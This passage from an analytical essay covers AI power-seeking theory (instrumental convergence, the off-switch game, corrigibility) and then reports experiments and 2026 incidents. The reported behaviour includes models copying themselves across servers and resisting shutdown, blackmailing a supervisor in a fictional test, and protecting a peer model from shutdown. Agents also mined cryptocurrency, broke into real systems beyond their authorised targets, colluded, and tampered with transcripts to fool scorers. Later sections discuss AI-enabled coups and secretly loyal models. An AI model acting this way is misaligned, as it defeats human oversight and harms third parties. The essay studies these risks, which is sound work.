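2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
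4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely would put the probability of all six at about 26%. But an AI system could escape correction in one domain even if the last two premises were false, and the same person would put the probability of the first four at about 41%.

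The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned how much the theorems contribute to this case. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argued that they face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he starts by distinguishing between finding something useful and pursuing it at any cost. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that catastrophe is likely, one would have to show that many AI agents would pursue power even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

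One of Thorstad's three objections to Turner and colleagues is that they change the subject, because an agent that avoids shutdown need not want to disempower humanity. This objection weakens the argument for catastrophe, but it matters less for people's ability to correct an AI system, since an agent that blocks a lawful stop order only to finish its work has already prevented correction.

Another objection is that the result depends on how the modeler represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favor entering it. Either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case we can learn little about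 ordinary shutdown by counting states either. This seems to me a serious problem for the counting argument, though not for the simpler point that an agent with work left to do loses by stopping.

Thorstad also questions why the rearranged rewards should matter. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would give a value system that favors robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with it. The same goes for an AI system if its training steers it towards some goals and away from others.

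Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. Such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. The risk of being caught can also remove the gain from buying servers in the earlier shutdown example. If there is a 40% chance that someone notices the purchase and shuts the agent down before it earns anything, it expects 0.6 × 20 − 2 = 10 units, no more than if it had bought nothing. Still, a bias towards preserving its desires could lead the agent to resist retraining.

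In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another option allows, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. On this view, survival usually brings more power than death, provided that a surviving agent could produce the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

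Most real options can't be ranked this clearly. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each, or raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should rule it out, while an agent that wants only one outcome should raise its chance to 1/2, since ruling out a different outcome would give it a chance of only 1/3. Neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict this in every case.

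An agent with near-absolute power could achieve almost any goal, so Tarsney expects the temptation to seize it to be strong unless the agent is already well placed or the attempt has serious downsides. But in a world where even the strongest agents have rivals, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do. Concentrated control of infrastructure could therefore strengthen the incentive to seek power, because an agent within reach of such control has more to gain.

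### The off-switch game

Designers might be able to give an agent a reason to accept shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The human can then allow the action or press the off switch.

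Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The off switch is useful to the robot because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, would provide no such information, so the robot would not have this reason to allow it.

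But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision at a rate of e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this is 2, the same as acting at once, so the robot no longer has a reason to defer. The more confident the robot is, the lower the error rate at which this happens.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate at which deferring loses its advantage |
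|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers only if it expects the human to be wrong less often than itself. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the robot relies on its own confidence, which may be misplaced. If it is wrongly 95% sure of itself, it will override a human who errs 6% of the time.

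Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence warrants lowers the value the robot can produce, more sharply when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Later papers relax the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human sends the AI signals about their preferences, but the AI leaves the switch alone only if it is still uncertain about those preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps. At each step, the AI either acts on its own or asks for oversight, and its incentive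 to ask comes from rewards it has learned, not from uncertainty about what the human wants.

The original game has only one human, so a robot that defers to its owner in this way has no particular reason to defer to a court that disagrees with the owner.

### How more resources change the incentive to defer

Resources affect the robot's choice in several ways, not always in the same direction. If they only multiplied every payoff by ten, acting would be worth 20 and deferring 60 − 100e, so the robot would still defer up to an error rate of 40%. Higher stakes alone therefore wouldn't make it bypass the human.

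Information matters more. In the original game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. With enough compute and customer data, it might raise its confidence from 60% to 95%, so that deciding for itself would mean accepting an error rate of only 5%. People lose little from this if the robot's confidence is justified, but the danger is that it has made an error that no amount of the available data would reveal.

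Resources can also make it easier for the robot to get around the human. If bypassing the switch reduces the robot's payoff by 1 unit, acting alone is worth 1 unit after that loss, and the robot defers to a human who errs up to 50% of the time. Once the robot owns the servers, or controls the software that can stop them, the loss may fall to zero, which would lower the limit to 40%.

The robot could instead use its compute to explain its plans. If a clear explanation cut the human's error rate from 45% to 10%, deferring would be worth 5 instead of 1.5, compared with 2 for acting alone. The robot's incentive to defer therefore depends largely on whether its resources improve the human's judgment or only its own.

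### The search for a corrigible agent

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. The standard formulation comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. They describe an agent that shuts down on request, doesn't deceive the people in charge, preserves safety measures and tends to repair them if they break. They tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best made the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

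The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a weaker requirement: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. His proposed agent compares only futures of the same length, so it would give up nothing to keep running longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this design can make the agent perform worse and doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. The paper describes how to transform any goal into one that meets Thornley's conditions, with an extension to ensure that any new agents the system creates are also corrigible. Without that requirement, an agent could launch a successor that ignores a stop order, then obey the order itself.

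*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right behavior depends on the circumstances. It replaces the button with shutdown requests of any kind, and it drops the rule that the agent must not cause them, since an agent about to cause a disaster perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. That seems reasonable, but designers would then have to specify when the agent must obey, and people may well order it to stop in a situation the designers forgot.

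*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward function can meet all five corrigibility criteria it takes from Soares. In these environments, shutting down earns zero reward forever, while tampering with the reward earns more than twice the normal maximum at every later step. An agent that only maximizes its total reward will therefore tamper. Designers could instead try several separate objectives, ranking deference to humans above the task.

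### From ideal agents to trained networks

Most of these results concern agents that always make the best possible choice. Deployed systems are neural networks that learn from text and then from rewards, and nobody writes their goals down as a formula. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to specify good rewards. They still expect their main conclusions to generalize, because researchers keep bringing learned policies closer to optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are similarly cautious about agents with limited abilities. Their model shows what such an agent would do if it could work out how, but not whether it would find a way.

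Thorstad thinks training on human text makes AI systems less likely to have badly wrong goals. Many examples of such goals involve simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignored the chests it was supposed to open. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but a model can describe the right choice and still make a different one when it has a task to finish.

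*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal will have an incentive to avoid human override, whatever the goal is. It accepts that an agent uncertain about its goal can have the opposite incentive, but conjectures that settled goals are the normal case in practice. It also acknowledges AI researcher Paul Christiano's rival suggestion that training could produce stable corrigibility by rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown.

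If a model's goals are settled, we would expect it to resist a stop order more when it has more left to do, is more confident in its plan and can get around the order more easily. If training has made it reliably corrigible, these factors should have little effect on whether it complies.

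## What AI systems have done when resources or shutdown were at stake

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI systems will copy themselves, seek resources or resist shutdown, and in 2026 several systems broke into real computers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international panel of experts, an AI system could escape human control only if it was able to undermine that control, was inclined to do so, and had the opportunity. The opportunity depends on where people deploy the system and what they let it access.

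A model that copies itself because researchers told it to has shown that it can, but not that it is inclined to. A model that breaks out of a badly sealed test may be no more inclined to escape than a model in a well-sealed one. It also matters why an agent takes money or computing power. The theory of instrumental goals predicts that agents will seek these resources for almost any task, so it fits an agent that takes them to finish its assigned work as well as one with plans of its own.

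### Whether models can copy themselves

An AI system that can copy itself to new machines is much harder to shut down for good, because someone has to find every copy. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, breaks this ability into four parts: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, installing them on other machines, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task.

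That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. RepliBench also scored every task separately, so a good score didn't show that a model could do them all in a row. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, one obstacle was that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies make before renting out machines.

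Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research combined the hacking and copying steps. They told an agent to break into a server, install a working model on it and check that the copy answered requests, with no further human help. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

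| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
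| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. These numbers measure ability, because the agents were only following instructions. The refusals are weak evidence about inclination. They also offer little protection, because someone who wants to spread a model that refuses 62% of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B did, can ask again.

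The experiment's main weakness is that the targets were easy. Each had one well-known type of flaw and no other defenses. The machines also had enough processing power to run a large model, which most web servers lack.

The copies could go on to make more copies. In one trial, after a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Qwen3.5-122B did worse as the chain got longer, with success rates of 19%, 9% and 6% at the first, second and third steps. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to do that, but at 33% it needs four. How fast defenders find and remove copies could therefore matter as much as how well the model hacks.

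In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied models that reproduce by training offspring or by copying and altering their own weights. Small language models could reproduce and evolve this way. Training offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for large models, so copying a model unchanged is the more immediate concern.

Developers have nevertheless given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed it as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards but removed it from the list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

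Evidence that models are inclined to copy themselves is thinner and depends heavily on the set-up. Air and colleagues cite two studies. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to software for managing a group of machines. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

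*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test in which an agent must keep an AI service running smoothly while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down. The agent has a reason to make copies even if its only goal is to do its job. Replication would be a problem if the agent ignored resource limits, but it would not show that the agent valued its own survival.

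### Whether models accept shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade ran the best-known shutdown experiment, first reported in 2025 and described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave thirteen leading models math problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted it as resistance if a model still answered later problems.

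OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

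Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that the models were confused about what people wanted. When they further strengthened the shutdown instruction by telling three leading models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was to replace them with a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more after hearing this, so the result is good evidence that these models were trying to finish the task rather than save themselves.

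Thorstad adds that the experiment involved no significant harm and only one kind of task. He also argues that the problem lay largely with one model, Grok 4. That is true of the runs with explicit instructions, but in the runs without them, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

The dispute matters more for theories about models' motives than for correction. Either way, the models kept running after a clear warning, and they could do so because they had access to the machine that held the shutdown script. In an emergency, an operator may not have time to find the right wording. The experiment is evidence that the models tended to put the task first. It is also evidence that the outcome depended heavily on their access, since a shutdown mechanism outside their reach would have worked whatever the prompt said.

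In February 2026, Palisade Research repeated the test with a robot controlled by a language model. It reported that the model resisted shutdown in 2 of 100 simulated trials when explicitly instructed to allow it. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 7%. Even 0.5% could be too high for a robot that can hurt someone.

In an experiment that put more pressure on the model, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that a model can choose blackmail in a fictional scenario that makes it easy, but it doesn't measure how often a model would do so in real use.

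In another study, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models tasks that would shut down a peer AI model. All seven acted to protect it, sometimes by deceiving people, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the peer's weights elsewhere, according to Fortune (2026). *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

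Self-preservation can't explain this result, because the models themselves were not at risk. They may have treated deleting a model as a harmful mistake, or imitated stories about loyal machines. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that an AI system assigned to supervise or switch off another will do so.

Some of these disagreements arise because researchers count different things as resistance. Schlatter and colleagues counted actions, while *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) also scores what a model writes. Under its rules, a model cooperates if it offers to finish a task or write handover notes, and resists if it pleads with the user, bargains for a delay or states that it would try to prevent shutdown. A model could therefore score badly on this test and still stop at once when someone switches it off.

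The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models now regularly recognize that a prompt is a test and may then behave differently, a problem that affects all these experiments. The incidents of 2026 are useful partly because nobody designed them to produce a particular behavior.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

In March 2026, news outlets reported that ROME, an AI agent, had tried to mine cryptocurrency during its own training. Researchers affiliated with Alibaba had designed ROME for programming. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), it diverted AI chips from its training to mining and opened a hidden connection to an outside server. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that, according to the researchers, nobody had explicitly instructed it to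 do so.

The team first took the agent's activity for an ordinary security breach. According to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*, the team noticed the activity because the company's firewall flagged strange traffic from the training servers, and they ruled out a planted instruction or other outside manipulation. They then stopped the agent, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026).

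The reports agree, but they all rely on the same paper by the team that built ROME. If the paper is right, ROME is the clearest case here of an AI system taking resources for something other than its assigned task. It is weaker evidence that ROME had a plan. An agent might mine cryptocurrency because it wants money for a later purpose, which would be a textbook instrumental goal, but it might also do so because its training data contained many examples of hackers mining on stolen machines. The incident is evidence about ROME's inclinations, but it doesn't settle which explanation is correct. ROME had the opportunity because its training system let it reach both the chips and the internet.

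### Claude models that attacked real systems

Anthropic has published far more detail about its own incidents. In July 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth case in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

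All four incidents happened during hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had also turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The seven runs involved each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number it needed to register an account. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of resource-seeking, which served the model's assigned task.

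Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from points midway through the incident, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The hints made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous.

An internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, which in July looked like a sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic reran that moment, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

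Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about harm. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal their actions, but this last finding does not cover their statements. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, and there was weak evidence that some of its statements did not match its internal state.

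These findings also come from the company that built the models, and it examined the fourth case only briefly. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigate all four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, not covered by these findings, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

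Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a real improvement, but the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate means for the real world.

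### Agents that worked together at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved many more agents. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

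The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they left one another messages through a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | A team noticed some of this activity |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the shared service | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that they need not stop it |
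| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | Stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created |
| July 23–29 | | Shut down the model family, then found and stopped one more version |

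Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the break-in. Its staff could have stopped the agents at any time, but for weeks they did not understand what they were seeing.

Three outside researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks in the test were impossible to solve as instructed. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked.

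The agents sought access and credentials to pass the test they had been given, but they also helped one another. To gain information for the group, some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, and sometimes crashed their own runs. An agent determined to preserve itself would not do this. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, yet over 90% of those active on the message board at its height joined in.

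At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample also showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of transcripts contained successful small-scale tests of ways to do it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But human investigators rely on the same transcripts, so further tampering could have misled them too.

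Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not read everything themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, even though it had taken part in the attack, and they caught several of its errors only after some time. They can't rule out that it misled them. They had also agreed with OpenAI to limit the investigation to seven questions, which did not include how the behavior arose in training.

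Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that on July 19, a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping an agent may not undo what it has gained if another agent can find what it left behind, even if that agent is a different model with a different goal.

### How close this comes to losing control

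The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to cause loss of control. Models could not yet work on their own for long enough, and they had been shown to persist despite attempts to stop them only in certain laboratory experiments. Experts disagreed widely about the future. Some thought human extinction was plausible, while others expected that AI would never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior in time.

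Parts of that assessment are already out of date. By July, agents were working for more than a day at a time, and groups of them had kept up a campaign against a well-defended company for several days. In Palisade's experiment, models had also broken into machines and spread across them in one sequence. Still, none of the incidents meets the report's definition. OpenAI shut down the model family within days of understanding what had happened, although it had to rebuild some of its systems.

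Skeptics see these incidents mainly as security failures. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argued that the same lessons apply to the incidents Anthropic disclosed (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*). Anthropic partly agrees and believes that proper isolation of the tests would have prevented its incidents. In this view, the incidents happened because weak containment gave the systems the opportunity, and ordinary precautions such as separating networks and limiting permissions would remove most of the danger.

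Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models would have hacked anything without prompting. Both companies did ask their models to hack something, which explains why the agents were hacking. But OpenAI's instructions restricted each agent to one specified flaw in its assigned target, and Hugging Face was not the target. The prompt doesn't explain why the agents went beyond what it allowed.

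Better containment also depends on people recognizing when it has failed. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages in May, but OpenAI did not stop the research model until July 25, more than ten weeks later. During that time the agents did little to hide from the people in charge, whereas a system trying to avoid correction would have good reason to hide.

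## How AI companies or their leaders could gain powers like a state's

A country's ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, workers to keep the economy going and taxpayers to hand over money, and any of them can refuse. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency ten months later.

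Company leaders face similar limits. They depend on their boards and senior executives, as Stead and Hobbs note, and on staff who can protest or leave. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. But protest doesn't always work. In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful governmental purpose". The deal enraged some employees, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, but they learned of it too late to prevent it.

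AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove this check. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could then seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They assume AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They also assume it can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers, though no army has such robots yet.

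A small group of soldiers can carry out a coup. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and about ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson explains that plotters mainly have to convince soldiers that everyone else already supports the coup, which is why they seize radio stations. A coup could succeed if 10% of a robot army secretly obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

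Holding on to power afterwards takes more people. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with it. Rulers whose AI systems ran the offices and factories might not need their citizens' cooperation or taxes. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect if a government can get most of its revenue from a few AI companies.

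### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identify is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. This loyalty becomes a problem when the leader's orders conflict with the law, though it can sound reasonable because a president or chief executive already has the authority to give orders to staff. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Davidson thinks current US law might allow robots that simply follow the commander in chief.

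AI could also be secretly loyal, serving one person while appearing to serve an institution. An executive at a leading developer would be in the best position to arrange this. The executive would first replace human researchers with AI systems that follow his orders, then tell those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until a later model designed or controlled military equipment. When the army inspected its robots, the original tampering would have happened several generations of models earlier.

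Davidson and colleagues thought in April 2025 that nobody could yet do this to a prominent model without coworkers noticing. Auditors' chances of catching it later depend partly on what they can access. In one experiment, auditors with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model missed it.

Exclusive access to AI capabilities is the remaining risk factor. A company might have good reasons to keep its most dangerous capabilities from the public and most of its staff, while its chief executive demands unrestricted use of them. Even when everyone uses the same model, whoever allocates the company's compute can give some people better results than others by allotting them more computing time. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored about 20% on AIME, a mathematics competition, with little computing time and about 80% with much more.

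### Which routes to power need infrastructure

The report describes four coups that rely on military AI, and the more familiar kind in which leaders use existing forces or dismantle checks on their power. It also mentions that a company might outgrow the state, but doesn't assess how plausible this is. The last column below is an inference about what infrastructure each route would require.

| Route | How it works | Infrastructure needed |
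|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military robots obey one leader even when the order is illegal | The systems that send orders to the robots |
| Secret loyalties | A developer's hidden allegiance reaches military AI | The machines, code and logs used for training |
| Hacking | Far superior AI finds flaws that many military systems share | Enough compute to run many copies of the best model |
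| Secret arms build-up | AI designs weapons and robots make them | Data centers, factories, electricity and materials |
| Conventional coup or gradual removal of checks | AI helps with strategy, propaganda, surveillance and selective prosecution | Government records and communications |
| Outgrowing the state | A company with an AI monopoly comes to own most of the economy | A lasting lead in compute, then industry in general |

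A head of state may need very little infrastructure of their own, because the army and the tax office already have it. The head of a company needs far more. A company that rents its compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, would also have to hide its plans from the cloud provider or involve the provider in them.

The amount of AI labor a group can command also depends on its compute. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will have 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, nearly 60 times what OpenAI used in December 2025. At 40% of peak speed, these chips would do about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Even a million workers, running around the clock, would put in as many hours as nearly five million people.

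### When a lead in compute grows

Compute helps a company build better AI, which speeds up research and brings in revenue to buy more compute. Rose Hadshar, one of the report's authors, argues in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI will tighten the link between money and power. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find willing people with the right skills, and large organizations are hard to coordinate. AI workers can be general-purpose, and an owner with enough chips can copy them at will.

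This loop doesn't necessarily make a lead grow, since rivals benefit from it too. Suppose one company has twice as much compute as its rival, and each spends all its revenue on the compute it will use the next year. If twice the compute brings in 2.3 times the revenue, and each further doubling multiplies revenue by 2.3 again, the lead grows from 2:1 to about 5.6:1 in five years. If each doubling multiplies revenue by only 1.74, the lead shrinks to about 1.25:1.

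Frontier AI costs a great deal to develop and little to provide to one more customer, which favors the biggest supplier. Automated research might matter even more. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's forecast of a 40% chance of three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. The forecast counts only progress from better software. If that happened, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have about as large an advantage as ChatGPT had over GPT-2. It could extend that lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its rivals or sabotaging their training runs. A government could also merge the leading developers into one project.

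Rivals also have ways to catch up. Each year, by the report's figures, the cost of developing a frontier model rises 2.5-fold, but the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds. A developer with a third of the leader's budget could afford to match today's best model in about a year, and one with a ninth could do so in about two. Rivals can also steal a model's weights. In an Epoch AI dataset, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since.

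Davidson and colleagues consider these trends weaker than the pressures towards concentration. That may be right if one company automates its research well before the others and keeps the results secret. Their view is less convincing while chips are scarce, because a richer company may only bid up their price.

### Claude Mythos and exclusive access

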